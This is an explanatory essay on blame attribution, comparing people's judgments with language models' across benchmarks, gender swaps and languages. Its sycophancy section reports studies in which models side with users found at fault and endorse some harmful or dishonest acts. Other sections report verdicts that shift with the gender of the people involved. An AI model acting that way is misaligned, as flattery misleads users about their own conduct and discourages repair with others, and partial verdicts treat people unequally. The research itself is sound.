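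Christian List and Philip Pettit added an argument about voting in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose the firm's three directors agree to shorten shifts if and only if drivers are dangerously tired and the firm can afford it. The first director thinks both are true. The second thinks drivers are too tired but the firm can't afford the change. The third thinks the firm can afford it but drivers are fine. A majority thinks each condition is met, but only one director wants shorter shifts. If the firm follows the majority on each condition, it must shorten shifts even though most of its directors oppose doing so. The same problem arises when combining several judges' verdicts. List and Pettit infer that a group's judgments are not simply the sum of its members' judgments. They think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand that choice, and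 controls what it does.

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still blame the directors for what the voting procedure produces, because they chose it. The sceptic can add that a company has no feelings, and that a fine takes money from shareholders and perhaps from employees who did nothing wrong. List and Pettit answer that blaming only individuals can leave nobody accountable for a serious wrong. One of their examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because the prosecution could not prove the offence against anyone senior enough for the law to identify with the company. If organisations cannot be to blame, they have a reason to divide decisions among so many people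 that no individual is much to blame either.

The argument for treating a firm as an agent doesn't support blaming an employee's family, who are not part of its decision structure, and it gives only limited support to blaming a new manager. A better argument is that people who take charge of an organisation accept a duty to answer for it, including for what happened before they arrived. That duty can justify expecting an apology, an explanation and even a resignation. It doesn't make the new manager a worse person, so it is hard to see how it could justify the fines that some people in Kashiwa wanted. A relative has usually accepted no such duty. Brian may owe the O'Neals a debt if Sam's profits paid for his education, but he could owe it without being guilty of anything. The extra money that participants asked of a biological grandson, whether or not he had benefited, is harder to defend.

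### The driver, the manager and the firm

The depot manager in the van case knew about the exhaustion and did nothing, so Lewis could blame the manager as readily as a respondent in Kashiwa could. To test whether a person or a language model blames people vicariously, we would have to replace the manager with a successor who started the day after the accident. A person or model that still gives the successor a fifth of the blame is using proxy logic, but one that only says the successor should apologise and change the rota may not be blaming the successor at all.

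The company in the Kashiwa story forbade speeding, and respondents still rated it at 3.52 out of 4 when the driver was working. The delivery firm set the dangerous shifts, so anyone who accepts that firms can be to blame has more reason to blame it than the Kashiwa company.

A claims tool that must produce percentages has a further problem, because its shares have to add up to 100. Suppose it learned from the Kashiwa ratings, counted a rating of 1 as no responsibility, and divided the rest between the driver and the company. The driver's share would be 79% if he was helping a friend and 54% if he was working, even though respondents thought him almost fully responsible in both cases. His share would fall because they held the company more responsible when he was working, but none of their answers supports holding him less responsible.

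## How do language models' judgments of fault differ from people's?

Language models agree with people about fault more often than chance, but still disagree in a large share of cases. Many are lenient towards the person asking, and they tend to judge the same conduct more harshly when it affects a woman. Whether these differences are errors depends partly on which people the researchers chose for comparison.

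### How often models and experts agree

Yu and colleagues put their 7,639 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to 32 models. An answer counted as right only if it matched the grade both experts had given. xAI's Grok-4.3 did best, averaging 58%.

The 32 models averaged 43% on the responsibility questions, while always giving the most common grade for that type of story would get 41% right. That is a better baseline than random guessing among the four grades, which would get about 25%, because some grades are much more common than others. Very small models pull the average down. Agreement with the experts rose with size among the 23 models that the researchers ran themselves, and the nine they accessed through companies' own services averaged 54.5%. Most of those nine were smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the leading models may agree with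 the experts more than any of these did.

Exact matching is also a strict test. Suppose the experts grade the cyclist "none", the driver "low" and the manager "medium", while a model grades them "low", "medium" and "high". Every grade is wrong, but the order is right. Yu and colleagues therefore also calculated a rank correlation for each of their invented stories. It is 1 if the model and the experts put people in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Grok-4.3 averaged 0.63. Across all 32 models, exact agreement was slightly better for responsibility than for blame (43% against 40%), while rank correlation was better for blame (0.40 against 0.35). Compared with their judgments of responsibility, the models were better at ranking people by blame but slightly worse at grading how much blame each person deserved, which is the task a claims tool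 has to do.

By this measure, models and experts differed most when one person had authority over another. For responsibility, Grok-4.3's rank correlation was 0.67 in stories without such a relationship, 0.32 in chains of command, and 0.23 when a parent or supervisor might have to answer for someone else's mistake. The experts also agreed less with each other about parents and supervisors. Those stories have only two people, so one different grade can change the correlation a lot. Still, the depot manager is in the kind of position that models and experts judge differently.

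Changing the instructions helped only a little. Asking models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 43.1%, and telling them instead to consider five factors from psychological theories of blame raised it to 41.9%. Asking them to review their first answer made no difference.

### Signs of a theory inside the models

The five factors, which come from theories such as those of Shaver, Weiner and Malle, are intention, obligation, voluntariness (acting without orders, threats or pressure), foreknowledge and controllability. The Path Model combines the last two as capacity. Intention here means only that the person acted deliberately, whether or not they wanted the result, so the van driver, who meant to reverse, acted with intention.

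Yu and colleagues looked for these factors inside five small models. They recorded each model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it passes through its layers as it processes text, at the point where it was about to give its grade. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether, for example, the person in the story had an obligation. For the invented stories, they trained each probe on seven types of event and tested it on an eighth type, so it could not succeed just by recognising a familiar plot. Guessing would score 50%. In three of the five models, probes for intention and obligation scored close to 90%.

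A probe can detect information the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the hidden states. For example, they shifted the states slightly along the probe's direction for obligation, toward more or less of it, and checked whether the grade rose or fell accordingly. A factor passed if the grade moved as expected on significantly more than half of the questions, both on its own and when compared with random shifts of the same size. Intention and obligation passed in all five models, for both responsibility and blame, when the researchers made the change 60% or 80% of the way through the layers. Results for the other factors varied by model, and controllability passed least often.

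These small models therefore contain something like parts of a theory of blame, and strengthening two of those parts makes their judgments harsher, as the psychological theories predict. But the researchers made these changes just before the answer, so the experiment shows little about how a model gets from the story to a judgment. It also does not measure how much weight a model gives each factor. A model could treat a manager's obligation as a reason for blame and still give it much less weight than the experts do.

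### Leniency towards the person asking

Chatbot users often ask about their own conduct, unlike the people in Yu's stories. Developers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 AITA posts in which voters had found the poster at fault. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

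The researchers chose only posts with that verdict, so the voters' rate of siding with the poster was 0% and any disagreement had to favour the poster. A model that made random mistakes would also have looked sycophantic. Results on two other sets of questions make random mistakes a less likely explanation. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did. In replies that took a clear position, typically about 1,400 out of 6,560, they also endorsed 47% of a collection of harmful or dishonest acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

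Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, tested four models on AITA posts, some decided for the poster and some against. This gives a better idea of the leniency gap, which is the difference between how often people and a model find the same posters at fault. The models blamed the poster in 4%, 8%, 18% and 25% of cases. Voters had blamed the poster in 17% of the posts on which one of the models, Llama, never changed its verdict, and their overall rate was probably close to that. If so, two of the models were much more lenient than the voters, and the other two were not. Sharma and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models were more lenient than the forum and changed some verdicts when the posts were translated.

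A model can be lenient without being sycophantic. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving a model the same quarrel twice, once from each side. A lenient model would excuse both people, while a model that sides with the user would blame whoever is absent. None of these studies did this, but Anthropic observed that Claude sometimes simply agreed that an absent partner was at fault, which suggests that models do take sides.

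Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a quarrel where AITA voters had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either supported the poster or agreed with the voters. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves more in the right, by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21%.

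In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The effects were smaller. The sycophantic chatbot increased people's sense of being right by 25% and reduced their willingness to repair the quarrel by 10%. These results are probably a better guide to ordinary use, because people know far more about their own quarrels than about an imaginary one. But the experiment only compared the two chatbots, so it cannot show whether people are less willing to apologise after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to nobody. It also measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised.

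Making the reply sound less human did not weaken its effect, and neither did telling participants that an AI had written it, so a warning label would probably not help much. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the study, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may explain the effect. If the van driver asks a chatbot about the accident, a reply that leaves out the cyclist could mislead the driver even if everything in it is true.

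Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the chatbot more. This is awkward for developers, because the second round of training rewards the replies that people prefer. The 11 models are from GPT-4o's generation. Companies have released many models since, so the 51% figure may not hold for current chatbots, although the incentive to flatter users remains.

### The gender of the people involved

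Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether gender affects verdicts. They took 11,270 AITA posts about a conflict between two people and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in four versions that varied the genders of the poster and the other person. In one post, the poster refuses to move near a partner's university because of the rent and the student debt. All four models excused the poster when both people were men, but three of them blamed him when the partner was a woman.

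The table shows how often the models found posters at fault and how gender affected their verdicts. A verdict flips if it changes when only one person's gender is changed. A flip favours women if the model excuses the poster when the poster is changed to a woman, or blames the poster when the other person is changed to a woman.

| Model | Posters found at fault | Verdict flips | Flips favouring women | Odds of blame if the poster is a woman | Odds of blame if the other person is a woman |
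|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (32B version) | 4% | 6.3% | 64% | 26% lower | 3.5 times as high |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8% | 5.2% | 73% | 52% lower | 8.1 times as high |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 10.7% | 73% | 35% lower | 9.2 times as high |
| Qwen-32B | 25% | 19.1% | 64% | 9% lower | 2.7 times as high |

The odds ratios in the last column can be large even though few verdicts flip, because most posts are clear cases and the other person's gender matters mainly in the few that are close. Odds are the chance of blame divided by the chance of no blame. If GPT-5 mini has a 10% chance of blaming a poster for how he treated a man, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises that chance to about 50%. If the chance is only one in a thousand, it rises to about nine in a thousand, and the verdict almost never changes.

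Part of the effect may come from sexuality, because changing one partner's gender also turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex couple, or the reverse. But when Sharma and colleagues analysed only the 6,855 posts that were clearly not about romance, making the other person a woman still multiplied the odds of blame by 2.1 to 4.2.

The researchers also asked the models to rate the other person in a sample of the posts. The models gave women about half a point more sympathy than men on a ten-point scale and rated them less responsible for the conflict. This resembles Alicke's account of people, in which a feeling about someone affects how an observer reads the evidence. But the ratings do not show that sympathy produced the verdicts. Telling the models to answer as someone from one of 19 countries did not remove the effect in any of the three models where the researchers could test this.

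In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their test, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 scenarios in which a user describes behaving badly, such as secretly spending shared money, and asks whether it was reasonable. Each scenario has one version with a male user and one with a female user. In scenarios about couples, the ten models put all the blame on the user about 23 percentage points more often when the user was a man. In public settings, such as a dispute at work, the gap was about 6 points.

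Sharma's results suggest that the gap may be larger for couples because models react more to the victim's gender than to the wrongdoer's. In the scenarios about couples, Si and colleagues changed both genders, comparing a man who wrongs his girlfriend with a woman who wrongs her boyfriend. In the public scenarios, they changed only the user's gender and left the other person's unstated. However, the two sets of scenarios also describe different kinds of behaviour, which could explain the difference instead.

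The gap between the models' judgments of men and women was narrowest for violence, at 19 points, and widest for invasions of privacy, at 26. If the models were harsher on men because a man who pressures his girlfriend is more physically dangerous than a woman who pressures her boyfriend, the gap should be widest for violence. The gap tended to shrink as the behaviour got worse, so it may be narrowest for violence because violence leaves less room for leniency towards anyone. Even so, physical danger cannot easily explain why the models judge reading a partner's messages to be worse when a man does it.

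These studies show that models treat men and women unequally, but they don't show that models do so more than people do. Social psychologists found the women-are-wonderful effect in people, who tended to evaluate women more favourably than men. Sharma and colleagues did not ask AITA voters to judge the rewritten posts, and the voters might have changed their verdicts too.

Smaller changes, such as a different pronoun, can also affect a model's judgment. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) describes a test of six model families on 550 sentences, each in 27 versions with different genders and pronouns. In one extreme case, the most accurate model was 19.6% more likely to call a sentence fair when it was about one non-binary person.

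### Nationality, race and religion

The evidence on other groups is less directly about blame. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) gave three models 140,000 prompts about people who succeed or fail at something, such as an exam. The names and descriptions indicated gender and also nationality, race or religion. The model had to choose effort, ability, task difficulty or luck as the explanation. For each group, the researchers added the model's probabilities for effort and ability and subtracted those for difficulty and luck. A positive score means that the model attributed the outcome more to the person than to the circumstances, and a negative score means the reverse.

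Raj and colleagues conclude that models give marginalised groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. Models often attribute failures to the person when that person is Russian, French, German, Japanese or Korean, and few readers would call all of these groups marginalised. The smallest model generally favoured explanations based on circumstances, while the two larger ones favoured explanations based on the person. The results are good evidence that a name or nationality can change a model's explanation, but weaker evidence of a consistent ranking of groups.

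Failing an exam also harms nobody else. If a model attributed one van driver's accident to lack of effort and another's to bad luck because of the drivers' names, it would probably blame the first driver more. But the research on culture shows that different explanations don't always lead to different verdicts, so researchers would have to test the verdicts directly.

### Agreeing about responsibility but not what follows

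A model can agree with people on one question about fault and differ sharply on another. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories from earlier research on people. In the stories, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. On a five-point scale, people rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43.

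Most people gave the kidney to the patient without the bad habit, but the models usually chose random selection and judged it unfair to decide by past behaviour. Letting the models reason at length before answering brought most of them closer to people on responsibility but, if anything, made them more inclined to choose at random. This suggests that their preference for random selection is stable rather than a careless error. Someone who thinks patients should get equal treatment regardless of what made them ill would say the models were right.

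The models also gave more weight to ignorance than people did, lowering their ratings of responsibility further when the patient had no access to information about the health risks. Similarly, a model might judge a van driver less harshly than most people would if nobody had told the driver about the blind spot behind the van.

### What "agreement with people" measures

A model's score for agreement with people depends on which people and cases the researchers chose. Yu and colleagues dropped every question on which their two experts disagreed, which removed 17% of the questions drawn from real life and 11% of those from invented stories. Among the invented stories, it removed 15% of the questions about parents and supervisors and 9% of those about people without any such relationship. The benchmark therefore under-represents disputes over whether a superior should answer for someone else's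 mistake, a question on which Japanese and American respondents also disagreed.

The 58% for Grok-4.3 isn't comparable to the 86.8% agreement between the two experts, because the experts' figure includes questions that the researchers later dropped. The remaining questions are all ones on which the experts agreed. A third expert would be a better comparison, and would probably disagree with them on some of those questions.

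The benchmark may also partly measure how well a model imitates these two graders. The researchers trained a small text classifier, with nothing like a chatbot's general knowledge, on some of the experts' grades and tested it on the rest. It did badly on the invented stories, but it matched the experts on blame in the real-life stories about 63% of the time, ahead of Grok-4.3 at 60% and every other model. The random split may have helped the classifier by putting the Chinese version of a story in the training set and the English version in the test set. But if the result holds, some of the gap between the best models and a perfect score reflects the two graders' habits.

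Sharma and colleagues kept only posts on which at least 70% of voters agreed. This makes the verdicts clearer but probably hides some of the effect of gender. Among the posts they kept, voters agreed slightly less on those with flipped verdicts (84–87%) than on the others (88%). If verdicts flip more easily in closer cases, they would have flipped more often on the posts left out.

The voters are not representative of people in general either. They chose to join a forum for judging strangers, they hear only one side of each story, and Sharma and colleagues describe the forum as largely Western. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that their human answers, which came from Reddit and advice columnists, probably reflect American norms. Translating AITA posts into a language such as Chinese doesn't help, because the stories still come from the same forum. Yu and colleagues say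 that their own translations do not broaden the cultural coverage.

Agreement also depends on wording. Hosseini and colleagues found that models were much less willing to say that a patient was "at fault" for not getting a kidney than that the patient was "responsible" for it in the same story. People's answers did not change in a comparable way, so a model that matches people on one wording can fail to match them on the other. Hosseini and colleagues also cite Schröder and colleagues (2025), who found that minor changes to a prompt substantially altered models' answers. A high score on one version of a scenario is therefore weak evidence that a model would agree with people when the same events are described differently, as they would be in the van driver's and the cyclist's accounts of the accident.

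### Three faults that need different remedies

A model's verdict may differ from people's because the model is inconsistent, favors one of the parties, or relies on one community's theory of blame. Most agreement scores don't distinguish between these three causes.

An inconsistent model gives different verdicts on the same case for no good reason. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini identical posts five times, 90–93% of its verdicts matched its majority verdict, so some of the flips in their main test must be noise. Random flips should go in both directions equally often, but GPT-5 mini flipped 3,502 times in women's favour and 1,326 times against. Noise might therefore account for about 2,650 of these flips, and the remaining 2,200 or so suggest partiality. A developer can reduce inconsistency by asking the model several times and taking the majority verdict, or by passing a case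 to a person when the verdicts vary.

If GPT-5 mini leans towards blaming a man for how he treated a woman, taking the majority of a hundred answers will only produce that verdict more reliably. Si and colleagues found that more reasoning did not consistently narrow the gap in verdicts between men and women, and sometimes widened it. Developers can test for partiality by swapping the parties' genders, names or roles, and then train the model to give the same verdict either way. A claims tool could also remove names and genders from a report before judging it. That is harder in a quarrel between spouses, where a difference in strength or income may be relevant. Countering sycophancy also requires getting the other person's account, or at least pointing out that it is missing.

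A model can be consistent and impartial and still apply the standards of AITA voters, two psychologists or the company that trained it. Training it on more verdicts from the same source would raise its score and make it rely more on that source. To detect this reliance, researchers need judgments from several communities, including judgments of cases on which people disagree.

The van case could reveal all three. A model is inconsistent if it assigns the driver 40% of the blame on one attempt and 70% on the next, with nothing changed. It is partial if it reliably assigns 40% when the driver asks and 70% when the cyclist asks. If it assigns 60% every time, whoever asks, it is neither, but the two readers who disagreed about the accident report would both still reject its theory of blame, one as too harsh on the driver and the other as too mild.

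## Do models judge fault differently in different languages?

A model that gives the van driver 60% of the blame in English may well give a different figure in Chinese. Researchers have found that models change a sizeable minority of their verdicts when the language changes, and that most of the models they tested judge somewhat less harshly in Chinese. They have much less evidence that a model answering in Chinese judges fault the way people in China do.

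### The developers' culture or the user's language

One hypothesis is that a model reflects the culture of its developers, who choose its training data and which answers it should prefer. If so, ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, should blame the delivery firm more readily than OpenAI's GPT models do, whatever the language of the prompt. The other hypothesis is that a model reflects the culture associated with the prompt's language, so ERNIE and the GPT models should all blame the firm more readily when prompted in Chinese.

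Some bilingual people's attitudes also shift with the language they read. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* cites research in which Chinese-English bilinguals had more positive attitudes to mental health problems when they read a scenario in English than when they read it in Chinese. A model might show a similar shift because people in Chinese-speaking societies wrote most of the Chinese text it learned from.

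Studies have found evidence against the first hypothesis. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to two surveys of values with people's answers, and found that American values persist in Chinese-made models. *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both American, scored slightly above published human averages for holistic thinking. In one of the tests by Raj and colleagues, the Chinese-made Qwen attributed outcomes to the person while the American-made Llama attributed them to circumstances, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

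*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found that, in Chinese compared with English, GPT gave more interdependent answers about the self and more holistic answers on tests of thinking style. ERNIE showed the same pattern.

### Why a colleague is always late

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, by Hu, Peng and colleagues, tested both hypotheses together. One of its eight tasks was Menon's attribution task, in which people in Hong Kong had cited the team's character more often than Americans did. The models read about an employee who was always late and rated ten possible causes, some to do with the individual and some with the group, on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 each answered 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. In the table, the rows for languages combine both models, and the rows for models combine both languages.

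| | Individual causes | Collective causes |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 4.74 | 2.93 |
| Chinese prompts | 4.68 | 3.05 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 2.81 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 4.75 | 3.17 |

Chinese prompts moved both ratings slightly in the direction that research on people would suggest. The models put far more weight on the individual in both languages, and the gap between the two kinds of cause shrank only from 1.81 points to 1.63. For individual causes, only ERNIE's ratings shifted reliably with the language. ERNIE also gave higher ratings than GPT-4o on both scales, which makes it hard to call either model more collectivist. It may just rate any cause higher.

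All 400 answers concern the same employee, so they show how two models respond to one story but little about how they would respond to others. Another of the tasks gives further reason for caution about generalising. When asked which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together, East Asians are more likely than Americans to pair the seagull with the sky. GPT-4o favoured such pairings more than ERNIE did. ERNIE also favoured them less in Chinese than in English, which a model that had switched to a Chinese way of thinking should not have done.

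Newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5. In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested ERNIE 4.5 again, along with seven other models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They wrote 30 stories, compared with the 12 Lu and colleagues had used, to test whether models attribute conduct to the person or the situation. They detected no overall effect of the prompt's language or the developer's country.

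That doesn't rule out an effect in particular models. Language made a clear difference in three of the eight (ERNIE, GPT-4.1 and Qwen), more than chance would normally produce. Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which may have reduced the effect of the language itself. These models have since been replaced. If the effect differs this much among models released at around the same time, a developer can't assume it will be the same in the next release.

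### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

Unlike these tests, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) asked models who was at fault. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning need not be in the user's language. A model's verdict might therefore change because it reads the story in Chinese or because it reasons in Chinese. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues tested nine models on all four combinations of story language and reasoning language, using English and Chinese. They also tested four models that could not complete all four. Two of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, did not reason in Chinese even when told to.

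The cases were 847 AITA posts and 1,048 dilemmas from CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgment. The researchers rewrote the dilemmas as first-person posts in the style of AITA and used language models to translate both sets.

Almost all the models were more lenient than the human verdicts. With everything in English, they found the AITA poster at fault in 39.6% of cases on average, while the forum's voters did so in 53.6%. For the Chinese dilemmas, the models' average was 29.7%, compared with a 50% figure that Li and colleagues derived from the original test's answer key rather than from votes. The leniency gap looks wider for the Chinese cases, at about 20 points against 14, but the answer key doesn't show how often Chinese readers of the rewritten posts would blame the poster.

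A developer's nationality made no apparent difference in these results. On the English AITA posts, the five models from Chinese companies found the poster at fault 40.1% of the time on average, compared with 39.2% for the other eight. Rates ranged from 30% to 55% among the Chinese models and from 28% to 52% among the others.

When both the AITA story and the reasoning were in Chinese, the average rate fell by about 5.6 points, but the change varied widely between models. Kimi's rate halved, from 29.9% to 14.8%, while Gemini's rose from 51.5% to 61.0%.

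In the nine models tested with all four combinations of story and reasoning language, the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the story. Changing the reasoning language shifted a model's rate of fault verdicts on AITA by 7.2 points on average, while changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same, at 6.9 and 3.3. Some of this difference comes from models that often didn't follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among the six models that nearly always followed it, the figures for both sets of cases together were 5.2 and 3.5.

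These are net changes, and many more individual verdicts changed. In one analysis, Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of answers in which the same model judged the same story and only the language of its reasoning differed. The verdict changed in 2,518 pairs, or 19%. The Chinese reasoning led to the milder verdict in 1,710 of these and the harsher one in 808, so the net shift toward milder verdicts was about 7% of all pairs.

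Changing only the language of the AITA stories flipped about 18% of verdicts, almost as many as changing the language of the reasoning did. Some models became milder and others harsher. If the van driver and the cyclist described the same facts to a model in different languages, they could get different verdicts, and neither could predict whom the change would favour.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that verdicts can also change when researchers alter only the narrator's point of view, so not every flip is due to language. A translation changes the wording of a story at least as much. To find out how many flips are due to Chinese in particular, researchers would need to compare the flips that follow translation with those caused by rewording a post in English.

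### Milder judgments or different priorities

A model could blame the van driver less in Chinese because it is milder towards everybody, or because it gives more weight to one factor, such as the manager's authority over the driver. Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly become milder and keep the same priorities.

They reached this conclusion by having five models score every story for the moral concerns in it: harm, equality, proportionality (whether people get what they deserve), loyalty, purity, and the authority of families and of institutions. They then fitted an equation that predicts a model's verdicts from these scores:

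log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇

Here p is the probability that the model finds the poster at fault, and each x is a story's score for one concern. b₀ measures how severe the model is apart from these concerns, and the other b's measure how much each concern raises or lowers the chance of blame. If only b₀ falls when the model reasons in Chinese, the model has become milder, but if the other b's change order, its priorities have changed.

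ERNIE's intercept, b₀, was 0.22 with everything in English and −0.94 with everything in Chinese. For a story that scores zero on every concern, this means the chance of a fault verdict was about 55% in English and 28% in Chinese. The order of the other coefficients stayed much the same between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 across the nine models.

This is reasonable evidence about broad moral themes, but those themes are not the parts of a theory of blame. The equation has no term for whether the poster acted deliberately, was exhausted, or had to answer for someone else. A model that accepted exhaustion as an excuse in Chinese but not in English might appear in this analysis to be merely milder in Chinese.

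The researchers' examples also fit poorly with their conclusion. In one AITA post, the poster has taken in a sister and her husband, who lost their home to their child's medical debts, and asks them to stop showering together. In English, the model blamed the poster for imposing a needless restriction on guests under great stress. In Chinese, it excused the poster, reasoning that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. In another case, the administrator of a discussion platform deletes every controversial thread. The model called this censorship in English but excused it in Chinese, citing China's emphasis on a clean cyberspace.

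In both examples the model applied a different norm, which is one of the ingredients of blame, rather than only judging more or less severely. The researchers chose these examples for their large changes in verdict and moral score, so such cases may be rare. A model could keep much the same priorities on average and still apply local norms in a minority of disputes.

It is also uncertain that the Chinese language caused the milder verdicts. Li and colleagues discuss several other possibilities:

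- **Length.** The Chinese reasoning contained about a quarter as many characters as the English. Chinese writing is compact, so this exaggerates the difference, but milder verdicts did tend to come with shorter reasoning. A model that reasons briefly about a one-sided story may never get as far as the absent person's point of view. Comparing answers of similar length would help to test this.
- **Persona.** To make a model reason in Chinese, the researchers told it that it was a native Chinese speaker who thought only in Chinese. That asks for a character as well as a language. In a small trial with 30 stories, they instead told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. This reduced the number of flipped verdicts by four for ERNIE and by one each for Qwen and Claude, too few to settle the matter.
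- **Translation.** The translators adapted the posts to Chinese social media, for example by replacing YouTube with the Chinese app Xiaohongshu. One Chinese version described a relative who "lives at home" with a slang term for idling, which could invite blame. When the researchers used Google Translate instead, the language of the reasoning still mattered about twice as much as that of the story. But the overall shift towards milder verdicts shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, though the difference between those two figures could be chance.

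A model that judges everyone more leniently in Chinese is probably not imitating Chinese speakers, since the studies that Park and colleagues reviewed did not find that people in interdependent cultures are more lenient.

Even in people, a verdict may change with the language for reasons other than culture. People who read a dilemma in a foreign language are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five than those who read it in their own. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites research that links this to weaker emotional reactions in a foreign language. On that account, the verdict can change without the reader adopting the morality of the country where the language is spoken.

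### Beyond English and Chinese

If a model adopted the standards of each language's speakers, it should agree with Hindi speakers in Hindi about as well as it agrees with English speakers in English. Farid, Lin and colleagues tested this in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), using dilemmas that speakers of six languages had answered. The current version of the study covers 13 openly available models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 from 2026. The table shows the models' average agreement with the majority of each language's speakers as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

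| Language | Agreement with its own speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Bad translation cannot explain these differences, because the judgments came from native speakers of each language. Farid and colleagues also looked for links between the models' choices and the moral values those speakers reported. They found none in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and only a few inconsistent ones in the other languages.

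Farid and colleagues then examined the reasoning of the model that had performed best. A second model classified the ethical ideas in it and found that weighing consequences dominated in five of the six languages, while duties came first in Hindi. They note that the Hindi result is broadly in line with research on South Asian societies. Yet the models agreed least with native speakers in Hindi, so whatever the models took from Hindi texts did not help them reach Hindi speakers' verdicts.

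Low agreement may arise because models are worse at some languages, rather than because they apply foreign values. Khandelwal and colleagues gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 a psychological test in which the respondent resolves a dilemma and then ranks the considerations that mattered most. The models' moral reasoning scores were much lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian or Chinese, and in Hindi ChatGPT did no better than random choice. Those models are now old, but the models in Farid's study were mostly small and also reasoned more briefly in Hindi. If a model gives a Hindi speaker an odd verdict on the van driver, it may have misunderstood the story.

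In the same study, researchers searched the training data of one model, OLMo 2, for phrases that matched its answers. About 89% of the web pages that matched its Chinese answers were in Chinese, and most came from Chinese sources. So a model can draw on local text without acquiring local moral standards. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers matched the training text exactly, which suggests that it was not just copying verdicts from that text.

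Blame can also depend on how well a society's institutions work. Whether the van driver should have reported the 14-hour shifts depends on whether inspectors would act on the report or the firm would simply fire the driver. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether models pick up a society's experience with its institutions from its language. Six models rated the acceptability of acts such as bribery and tax evasion in nine languages, from Danish, spoken where corruption is very low, to Bengali, spoken where it is high.

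In the first study, the prompts mentioned the institution openly, for example by asking about an informal payment to an official for a permit. Language explained less than 0.2% of the variation in almost 50,000 ratings, and differences between languages were no larger for these acts than for private ones such as deceiving a friend.

The second study added versions that left the state of the institutions unclear. Ratings now varied more between languages than they did for private matters, but Powdthavee's main preregistered comparison, between the unclear and explicit versions, was not statistically significant. Across all nine languages, differences in ratings did not clearly follow differences in institutions (the correlation was 0.16). The correlation rose to 0.52 when he left out Chinese, a decision he made after seeing the data and describes as exploratory.

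If this pattern holds up, a model's assumptions about what a user leaves unsaid may depend slightly on the language the user writes in. A driver who wants the model to consider that complaints at the depot get people fired would do better to say so than to rely on the model to infer it from the language.

### Can a language or a nationality stand in for a culture?

Writing to a model in a particular language does not reliably get a user judgments based on the theory of blame held by that language's speakers. The models' explanations change too little and too inconsistently between languages for that. The models are also more lenient in Chinese, a pattern not found in the research on people, and they agree least with native speakers in some of the languages where a local standard would differ most from an English one.

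Language is also a poor guide to which society a person belongs to. People in Madrid and Lima both speak Spanish, and English is an everyday language in both Lagos and Los Angeles. The students in Taipei explained the two shootings more by character than by circumstances, even though they were reading Chinese. Even a model that adjusted its judgments perfectly to each language would still have to choose among the societies that share it.

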